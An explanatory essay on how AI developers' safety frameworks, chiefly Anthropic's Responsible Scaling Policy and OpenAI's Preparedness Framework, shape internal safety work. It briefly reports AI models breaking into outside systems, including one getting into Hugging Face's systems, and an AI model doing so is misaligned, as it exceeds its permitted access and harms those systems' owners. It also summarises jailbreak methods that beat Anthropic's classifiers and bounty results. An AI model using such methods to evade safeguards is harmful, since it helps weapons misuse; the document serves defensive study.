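# How AI developers' written safety frameworks discipline the company and strengthen its safety staff

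## What a safety framework is and how it might change a developer from within

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer sets out what protections each dangerous ability of its models requires and who decides whether a model is safe enough to train or release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The frameworks cover extreme harms, such as weapons that could kill as many people as a pandemic, and developers deal with more ordinary misuse in other policies.

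Safety frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, protection Y must be in place, or we delay". Anthropic chose this form because it was writing rules for models that did not exist yet. When it announced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023. Models now browse the web, run code and act on their own over many steps.

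### The parts of a framework

A developer starts from a short list of risk categories. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, covers four: help making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help inventing new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems (those with aims their developers did not intend) in places where people rely on them heavily, and the automation of research. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, also has a threshold for cyberattacks, which are not on Anthropic's list.

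For each category, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protections. A model reaches Anthropic's lowest weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold for automated research is more quantitative. Anthropic considers it reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a year at double speed brings 9 × 9 = 81.

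Safeguards protect against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model. Anthropic groups them into numbered sets called AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, includes classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), access controls for trusted users exempt from that screening, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around it. It also includes security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

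Anthropic also committed to a testing schedule, at first a full round of tests every three months. Version 2.0 of its framework changed this to a round after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Schedules like these are close to fixed triggers, conditions precise enough that anyone with the figures can see whether they are met. Since version 3.0 the regular requirement has been a Risk Report, an assessment of the overall risk from Anthropic's models, published every three to six months with some redactions. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

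That standard is judgement-based, because someone has to decide what counts as significant. So is the one Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry, a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become much more likely. The formal version of such an argument is a safety case, a structured demonstration, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats them as something the company is still building towards. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* goes some way in that direction, using eight numbered claims to argue that the danger from misaligned models is limited.

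The remaining part of a framework is the right to amend it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version, with a log of changes, by the day it takes effect. Some frameworks also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer relax its commitments, for instance if a competitor does not match them. After OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

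### One model, from test result to release

Suppose Anthropic has trained a new model, here called Heron, and its scores on biology tests come back high.

The company's specialists have to judge whether Heron is over the lowest weapons threshold, and test scores alone will not be enough to decide. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic says it has applied the safeguards anyway in such cases. Heron therefore gets the ASL-3 protections, and testers try to get past them.

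The Responsible Scaling Officer then decides whether to approve the release, based on the specialists' assessment. The same officer may have let staff use Heron internally weeks earlier. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated safety goals that the company grades but does not treat as binding. Under one goal, retired in October 2026, the officer could "(and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before an audit of the model's behaviour was complete, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

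If Heron is well ahead of its predecessors, Anthropic publishes an analysis of its risks, and the next Risk Report covers them more fully. Specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the board and the Trust receive the report together with the internal criticism. Their explicit approval is required only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Heron adds little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic must get an outside review if Heron crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also ask for an outside review at any time.

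At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders from different functions, would review one report on what Heron can do and another on its safeguards. It would then estimate the remaining risk and advise on release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the decision to the company's leadership, who can approve or reject the advice, while the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. If Heron reaches High, the lower of the framework's two thresholds, OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model. If Heron reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

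In both companies, specialists produce the evidence and a few senior people make the decision. Neither procedure gives a safety researcher a veto.

### Versions and laws

| Date | Developer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | RSP 1.0, the first safety framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, beta version |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, first version |
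| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | RSP 2.0, with more flexible tests and safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, second version |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.1, with new and divided thresholds |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.2, with a narrower ASL-3 security standard |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, third version |
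| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.0, a complete rewrite |
| 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 |

Anthropic works under version 3.4 of its safety framework. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was preparing a new Preparedness Framework, but on 1 September it was still using the existing one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model, Astra, at the Critical cybersecurity threshold for the first time. Smaller developers adopted frameworks partly through the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies promised governments they would write them.

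Some legislators have since made safety frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Anthropic groups the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act with these rules. The laws let developers write their own frameworks, and they have led OpenAI and Anthropic to keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and kept the Preparedness Framework as the statement of its own practice, including where that practice goes beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the RSP. Both companies can therefore still rewrite their voluntary frameworks themselves.

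### Four claimed effects and one objection

A framework might only describe what the company would have done anyway. Those who think it does more claim that it has four effects on the people inside the company.

A safety framework sets deadlines. If a model cannot ship without a safeguard, teams have to finish the safeguard by the time the model is ready or delay the launch. The framework also protects against wishful thinking, since people who set the standard before they have a lucrative model will find it harder to talk themselves into lowering it. Engineers, salespeople and executives all know what a launch requires, and know that the others know. An employee who objects to a launch can point to the company's own published promise.

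Anthropic is most confident about the first claim. It credits its policy for the classifiers it built to meet the ASL-3 standard, and adds that the requirement made the importance of safeguards clear to a "large and growing organization", which also bears on the third claim. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also names common knowledge as an early goal, but he means knowledge across the whole field about whether AI systems are becoming dangerous. On the fourth claim, a framework offers much less than the stop-work authority in some hazardous industries, which lets any worker halt an operation they believe is unsafe without being punished. Anthropic gives its staff a channel for reporting breaches and promises to protect them from retaliation.

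The objection to all four is that the people a framework restrains also wrote it and can change it. Anthropic can amend its framework without any outsider's consent; the Trust gives its opinion and the board votes. Often an amendment is unnecessary, because the Responsible Scaling Officer's listed duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Version 3.0 of the framework became controversial because Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards.

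A smaller case shows the difficulty better, perhaps because little was at stake. In a review of the policy's first year on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) discloses that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. The company took its rule seriously enough to report a three-day delay, but it also responded by extending the interval to six months, on the ground that hurried tests were worse. That may well be right, but a company would also say this if the rule had simply become inconvenient.

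Defenders reply that rewriting a public promise does some harm to a company's reputation. Williams and Freund thought the old pledge had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, though they had already doubted that the company would ever pause. It is hard to tell how large that damage would be and whether it affects leaders' decisions.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

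Most of what the public knows about life under a framework comes from the people who wrote it, worked under it or left because of it. Anthropic, for example, was judging itself when it said that its policy had worked as a forcing function. Williams and Freund make a similar complaint about the newer arrangements, under which Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outsiders do see more than they used to. METR, an independent nonprofit, evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk claims. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access like an employee's. But these outsiders mainly study the risk from the models, and only incidentally what happens in a meeting when somebody invokes the framework.

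There is also no comparison group, because the three leading developers adopted frameworks within eight months of each other. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without a framework. Comparing a company before and after adoption helps little, since its models, revenue and headcount were all growing fast. Companies that volunteered to adopt frameworks early may already have been inclined to be careful.

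Several pressures now push developers in the same direction. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. The framework appears to have played a part, but it may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern both to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold and to a separate incident in which one of OpenAI's models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Either might have been enough to prompt the pause.

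Anthropic's decision to delay a model in autumn 2026 is just as hard to interpret. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company told investors on 10 November that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Within three weeks Amodei had announced that the next Claude model would be delayed by at least six weeks. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reports that the start of training moved from November to January, whereas CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the release was postponed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework requires a delay at that threshold only in particular competitive situations, such as when the company has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. Amodei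 announced the delay in an essay proposing new legislation, after a year in which models from both companies had broken into outside systems. The threshold may have prompted the decision, or helped to justify one that the incidents and the politics had already made likely.

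## Deadlines and targets for safeguards and security

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is better evidence that a framework can lead a company to do safety work than the more dramatic delay of autumn 2026. Anthropic released the model with its ASL-3 protections switched on, after months of preparation across the company. The researchers' papers, the company's reports and Karnofsky's account of the effort are all public, so outsiders can follow how a threshold became a list of tasks with a deadline.

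### From forecast to launch condition

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 under the older ASL-2 rules because it judged the model to be far enough below the weapons threshold. But the model had improved on some of the tests that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and the company expected its next models to come close to the threshold or cross it. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), published that March, described "early warning" signs, including expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to launch its next most advanced model with ASL-3 protections whether or not the model turned out to need them. It wanted to be ready before the rule applied, and it expected the first version of the protections to need a lot of fixing.

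The forecast became a deadline because the framework required the stronger protections unless Anthropic had established that a model was well below the threshold, which became harder with each new model. Anthropic never determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and by Karnofsky's account even a well-funded randomised trial had not settled the question nine months later. If the rule had required proof of danger, Anthropic would not have been obliged to have the protections in place by May 2025.

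They had to deliver a system "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its knowledge of weapons. In practice this meant resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky lists the work this required beyond the research itself. People had to build the filters into the production systems, keep those systems fast and cheap with the filters running, and update the systems whenever the filters changed. They also had to answer customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked and decide which customers deserved an exemption. The partner companies that also offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters.

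These jobs fell to people with other priorities, different managers and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks such a project normally ends with only some people caring about it and weak protection, because so many things have to go right. He credits the policy with the different outcome here. In his account, researchers gave priority to the filters largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Everyone in the company also knew that this was a declared goal with leadership's support, so anyone whose decision endangered it could expect friction and perhaps a call from senior management. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in the relevant decisions and met regularly with people in many departments. Karnofsky concedes that companies often complete projects that need many teams, but he considers this an odd goal for a business and has a strong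 impression that the policy is why it got the priority it did.

The pressure continued after the launch. Anthropic had written a report for its board and the public on why its safeguards met the standard. When staff later proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the report's next update.

Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, because his account suits the new policy he led, which has public targets and no threat of a pause. He is more persuasive because he also reports failures and says he is "pretty uncertain" whether jailbreak resistance deserved all the effort it got. There is also evidence from before the debate over version 3.0. In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) stated in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper that introduced the filters, that they had done the work as part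 of Anthropic's commitments under the policy.

### The filters

A Constitutional Classifier is a language model trained to recognise dangerous exchanges. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes example questions and answers on both permitted and forbidden subjects. Other steps translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and the classifier is trained on the result. In the first design, one classifier read the user's question and a second read the answer as it appeared. After each token (a word or part of one), the second classifier estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful, and it cut the answer off if the estimate went too high.

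Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. About 183 actively looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that extracts detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. The test focused on universal jailbreaks because an amateur building a weapon would need help with many steps. Testers tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and a successful report could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half the marks of an answer from a model with no safeguards. The testers sent in 113 reports over an estimated 4,700 hours, and none showed a method that got the model to answer all ten questions.

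The team also sketched why partial success might not help an attacker much. The best rate at which any tester got detailed answers was 60%. If a weapon takes ten independent steps and an attacker matches that rate on each, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The researchers offer this only as an illustration. Real steps are not independent, and a patient attacker can try again.

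That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a product anyone could sell. The team then trained a smaller version to block chemical-weapons questions. With it, Claude refused over 95% of automated attacks of kinds that were not in the version's training data, compared with 14% without it. The smaller version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations sampled, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. People attacked the prototype, but the smaller version faced only automated attacks, so the impressive results come from two different systems.

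The classifiers held up less well in a public challenge. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, and four answered all eight after an average of 50 hours' work. The company also warned in the report that the classifiers it was about to deploy were smaller and tuned to refuse less, so they might be weaker than those used in the challenge.

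Later versions mainly used less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that had beaten the first design. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question through a long piece of harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to answer in riddles or code words that looked harmless unless read with the question. The team replaced the separate input filter with an "exchange" classifier that reads question and answer together. It was stronger but used 50% more compute. To reduce this, they added a first filter that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final system, the first filter is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal signals. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already produced those signals. It passes about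 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system blocks an exchange based on a weighted average of the two scores.

| System | Serious flaws found, per attack queries | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 13 in 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
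| Final system, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system costs far less than the first design, but its gain in strength is less certain because the evidence for it is a single flaw found in 1,736 hours of testing. At the first design's rate, testers would have expected to find between three and four flaws in 198,000 queries. If the attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The paper also compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the first design refused only 0.073% when measured side by side with the final system.

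In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, a long-standing critic of Anthropic estimated that about ten hours' work will jailbreak any model, a minor inconvenience to someone who plans to spend months on a weapon. The critic said they had spent only about five hours on the question, and the published tests suggest a longer search, since the one serious flaw in the final system took 30 hours to find. That is still short compared with a weapons project. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The classifiers are worth having because they slow misuse and leave more traces for Anthropic to notice, but the critic is right that they will not stop a capable and patient group.

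The launch deadline also left some systems uncovered. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models from May 2025, when it first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it revised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The deadline had made people finish the filters on the products they were launching, but it gave nobody a reason to check a system that was not launching.

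### Security and the limits on outbound data

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company added more than 100 security controls and had 5.2% of its employees working on security, at the low end of the 5 to 10% it had anticipated. Employees who need access to the weights must now give a reason, use a physical security key and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires.

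Most of these measures are common practice elsewhere, but the limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights is unusual. It works because the weights are so large that copying them through a slow connection takes a long time, during which somebody may notice. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them at ten megabytes a second, and more than eleven days at one megabyte a second. In 2025 the limits were preliminary, and Anthropic described them as a step towards making theft slow enough to detect. The company reported that setting a cap had already helped in another way, by forcing it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

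Karnofsky regards the outbound limits as "a pretty good bet" but thinks others could reasonably disagree. He doubts that theft of the weights was the best focus, and he takes some of the blame for emphasising it. He worries that the company neglected what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it excluded such employees, as the text did by the time Anthropic activated ASL-3. He thinks the company probably met that lower bar even without the outbound limits. On either reading, it is hard to show that the standard required the limits, which took up so much of the effort.

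Publishing a security target seems to have a real drawback. Security has hundreds of parts, and a standard that names one of them draws people towards that part and away from the others. This is less of a problem for jailbreak filters, which are useful mostly because they block jailbreaks, so a target for blocking jailbreaks matches the filter's purpose.

### Targets out of reach

The next level, ASL-4, went worse. Anthropic had left it largely undefined, but staff generally understood it to mean protecting the weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps resisting their jailbreaks too, once models reached the next thresholds for weapons or automated research. Leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models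 so severely that the effect was similar. Anthropic made the same point by citing the research institute RAND, which said that the highest grade of security it had defined, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible".

He says this removed the urgency that had driven planning during the ASL-3 effort. Teams could gamble on projects that would probably waste a great deal of work, or improve security bit by bit and hope that regulation or slow AI progress would keep them from being tested. Admitting that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would have meant a unilateral pause or slowdown, so there was also pressure to conclude that it had not.

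Some people at the company seem not to have shared his pessimism at the time. The critic in the comments recalls telling many Anthropic employees that protection against state hackers was unachievable, and being told that the company was on track. If that is accurate, the target failed partly because people who should have challenged it were confident the company would meet it. Karnofsky says that when he helped devise these policies, he assumed companies knew better than he did what was feasible and would object to anything that was not.

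He concludes that a target works when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning it will still look like the best use of effort if circumstances change. He compares this to running five kilometres, where a runner trying for a personal record goes faster than one trying for the world record.

Karnofsky's rule is sensible, but his own best case fits it awkwardly. When Anthropic committed to resisting jailbreaks, almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks. The company set the goal by asking what would make the risk low, and learned by trying that it was achievable. A planner following Karnofsky's rule might well have chosen a goal that was more certain to be met. The goal also became more achievable when Anthropic read "robust" to mean putting "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm, while acknowledging that stricter readings were possible.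 Karnofsky himself doubts whether the effort was worth it, so it is unclear whether the case meets his third condition. ASL-3 also differed from ASL-4 in other ways, since it was only months off and its requirements were written down in detail. Any of these differences might explain the difference in urgency, and one company's experience with three targets is not enough to tell which did.

### The Roadmap and its record

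Version 3.0 of the policy put the rule into practice through the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic states how confident it is of meeting most of the roadmap's goals, and it does not promise to delay a model if it misses one. While drafting the roadmap, the team asked who would need to work on each goal and whether those people thought it feasible. All full-time employees get the unredacted version (Anthropic, 2026), which matters if the roadmap works mainly by letting employees know what their colleagues are supposed to be doing. The company reserves the right to change goals but says it will "strive to avoid" weakening them merely because it cannot meet them.

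The first eight months produced this record, mostly from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Early: finished 29 March |
| Choose long-shot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as met on 2 April |
| Follow-up goal on customer data, or a notice that there would be none | 11 May 2026 | Dropped: notice given 5 May |
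| Study of working under extreme security, first phase | 15 May 2026 | Changed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" without the physical security part |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution (the text on how Claude should behave) | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, retired 19 October |
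| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Early: finished 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of internal development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, widened in October |

Two of the goals Anthropic met around April, writing a report and choosing some projects, were easy, and the company had said it was highly confident of both. The automated search for jailbreaks was a research problem in which it had only moderate confidence, and the results could be compared with those of outside bounty hunters. Anthropic's automated system attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions that human testers had faced between April and September. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question and matched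 it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

That is a substantial result, though it does not prove that the goal was demanding. AI systems improved quickly during 2026, so a target that looked hard in February may simply have become easier. If Anthropic can automate the search for jailbreaks, outsiders with strong models may learn to do so too. The classifiers would then be less secure than in 2025, when finding a jailbreak took hours of skilled labour.

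The changed goals are harder to judge. Anthropic said it postponed the extreme-security study to put people on the broad improvements, which it thought would do more good sooner. This is the correction Karnofsky had wanted, but a company that had fallen behind would also give this reason. On customer data, Anthropic said another dated goal would not help as a "forcing function" because other internal processes would be enough, which suggests that the published date had not driven that work.

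The retirement of the Constitution goal weakens the case most. Anthropic had kept the document current and published its assessments of Claude's behaviour, but it admits that it tested its arguments for Claude's good behaviour less extensively than planned. It had also checked samples of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, but it stopped checking routinely after finding nothing that existing reviews had missed. The checks may have been redundant or too weak to find anything. Since 19 October, alignment, one of the Roadmap's four areas, has had no dated goal of its own, although the monitoring goal touches on it. The company says it is thinking about which goals would work best.

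Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who blogs as thezvi, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's "public goals" are not commitments, and that it promises good arguments but decides for itself which arguments are good. Anthropic has so far graded itself more candidly than that objection would predict. It published the shortfall on the Constitution goal and the eleven-month gap in its filters, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited it with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. But a company can report its results candidly and still set easy goals, and the people who choose the goals know better than anyone what they can already do. The mixed results are mildly reassuring on this point, because a company that set only easy goals would have met them all.

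### Would the work have happened anyway?

Customer demand probably does not explain the jailbreak filters, which blocked some customers' requests and used more of Anthropic's computing. Customers do care about security, and large businesses expect many of the ASL-3 controls from any supplier, so Anthropic would probably have done some of that work without the framework. The limits on outbound data are more likely to have resulted from the framework.

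Incidents had not forced Anthropic to act on biological weapons either. The company wrote in 2025 that the danger of AI helping individuals make such weapons was "not yet empirically established". Incidents do explain some of the newer goals. Anthropic justifies its plan for automated attack investigations by pointing to espionage campaigns that had already misused Claude. The law came too late to explain the filters, since California's statute took effect seven months after Opus 4 was released. Karnofsky also observes that regulators have not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards.

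Comparisons with other developers help only a little. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar two-tier filter at OpenAI, where a quick classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology. Anthropic says some other companies have built comparable filters but does not name Google DeepMind among them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both already had frameworks, so similar filters there would show that the safeguard is feasible but not what caused it. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is a closer parallel, but in that case a threshold and an incident came at the same time.

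The remaining explanation is the convictions of Anthropic's own staff. Many of them worry about catastrophic misuse, and the company's researchers might have built classifiers without any policy. The billing, product and partnership teams seem less likely to have rearranged their work around the classifiers without one. Karnofsky himself thinks most of the effect of frameworks depends on having "some people who take them seriously", and that a company which adopted one only to look good would probably abandon it when it began to hurt the company.

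## Committing in advance as a guard against motivated reasoning

The ASL-3 deadline motivated the people who had to build the protections. Other people had to judge whether the model needed those protections, and at a company with a model to sell, most of them will hope it does not. That hope is strongest just before a launch, when the company has paid for the training and a rival may be about to release something similar. This is why supporters of frameworks want the standard set before anyone has a particular model to defend.

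The idea of committing in advance is much older than AI. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he tells them to tie him tighter if he asks for release. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used this episode to explain self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In his account, people bind themselves when they act now to make a certain later choice more likely, and the act must set up some cause outside their own heads. The ropes and a crew that cannot hear the song are such causes, but a resolution to be strong is not.

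A developer that writes its own rule, can amend it and employs the people who apply it has not obviously bound itself in this way. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, although the text always allowed revision. Habryka answers that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment whenever they like. He imagines a website that promises never to pass on private messages, then uses a clause in its privacy policy to drop the promise. Karnofsky says that changing the policy was far from easy, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and it took a year. By Elster's test, a year's delay binds a company only weakly. It would stop the company from rewriting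 the rule in the week of a launch, but not ahead of a threshold that everyone can see coming.

### How hopes affect judgement

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reason towards a welcome conclusion. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the experiments on it. People who only want to be accurate think harder and use better methods, while people who want a particular answer search their memory for facts and rules that favour it, without noticing that they would have found different ones had they wanted the opposite answer. They still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, so, in Kunda's words, they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

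Motivated reasoning distorts a judgement more when the evidence leaves more room for interpretation, and tests of dangerous biological knowledge leave a lot. Fixing the criteria in advance reduces that room, because nobody can then choose a standard to fit the result.

In some of the studies Kunda reviewed, telling people they would have to justify their judgements to others reduced bias, but only if they learned this before seeing the evidence. A framework that requires a published risk assessment meets this condition, because staff know before they run a test that they will have to explain how they interpreted the results. But the subjects in these studies, unlike staff preparing for a launch, had no reason to prefer one answer to another. And in one experiment, people made worse judgements when they had to justify them, because they gave weight to irrelevant details.

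### Evidence that fixing the criteria first changes the result

In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen had people assess an applicant for chief of police, who was either a man or a woman and either streetwise or well educated. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever qualification the man had, though they did not think him tougher or better educated than a woman with the same record. In a later experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who had to say which qualifications mattered before they learned the applicant's sex.

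The bias itself has not replicated well. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, repeated the original police-chief experiment on a much larger scale, with Uhlmann as a co-author, and found close to the opposite: men now favoured the female applicant, especially when the experimenters had encouraged them to feel objective. The team suspects that some men were anxious not to look sexist. Participants who thought themselves highly objective also tended to choose criteria that suited the woman, so the criteria still favoured the preferred candidate even though the preference had changed. The team did not repeat the experiment in which people committed to criteria first.

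An experiment by Charles Ebersole (2019), which Tierney and colleagues re-analysed, is better evidence that committing in advance guards against motivated reasoning. Participants read about studies that used different methods and reached different conclusions about whether home care or day care is better for children. They thought more highly of whichever method supported what they already believed. Those who had to say which method they trusted before seeing any results showed no such bias.

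The same data gave no support to the idea that wishes distort judgement. Some parents believed that home care was better but used day care, or planned to, and so had reason to hope they were wrong. A 2011 experiment had found that such people judged the evidence according to their hopes, but in the larger study they followed their beliefs. People who already had children were also no more biased than people who only expected to have them, which is some evidence against the claim that bias is greatest when the stakes are highest. These findings may matter less for AI developers, because staff who have spent a year on a model and its safeguards probably both hope and believe that it is safe. But favouring evidence that fits one's beliefs can be sensible. An engineer who knows a model well may be right to doubt a surprising test result, and a strict rule prevents the company from using that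 knowledge.

Medicine provides evidence from higher-stakes decisions. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of heart disease drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Around 2000, the institute's researchers began registering their trials on a public website. Before publishing, they had to name their primary outcome there, meaning the main result by which to judge the treatment. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

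In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment still produced a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one. If none of those 12 were among the two outright successes, and the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, as many as 14 trials could have reported a success. That would be 56%, almost exactly the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot infer a cause, because ordinary heart care had improved, which left a new treatment less to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. They could rule out some other explanations, such as a change in the use of placebos, since about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%).

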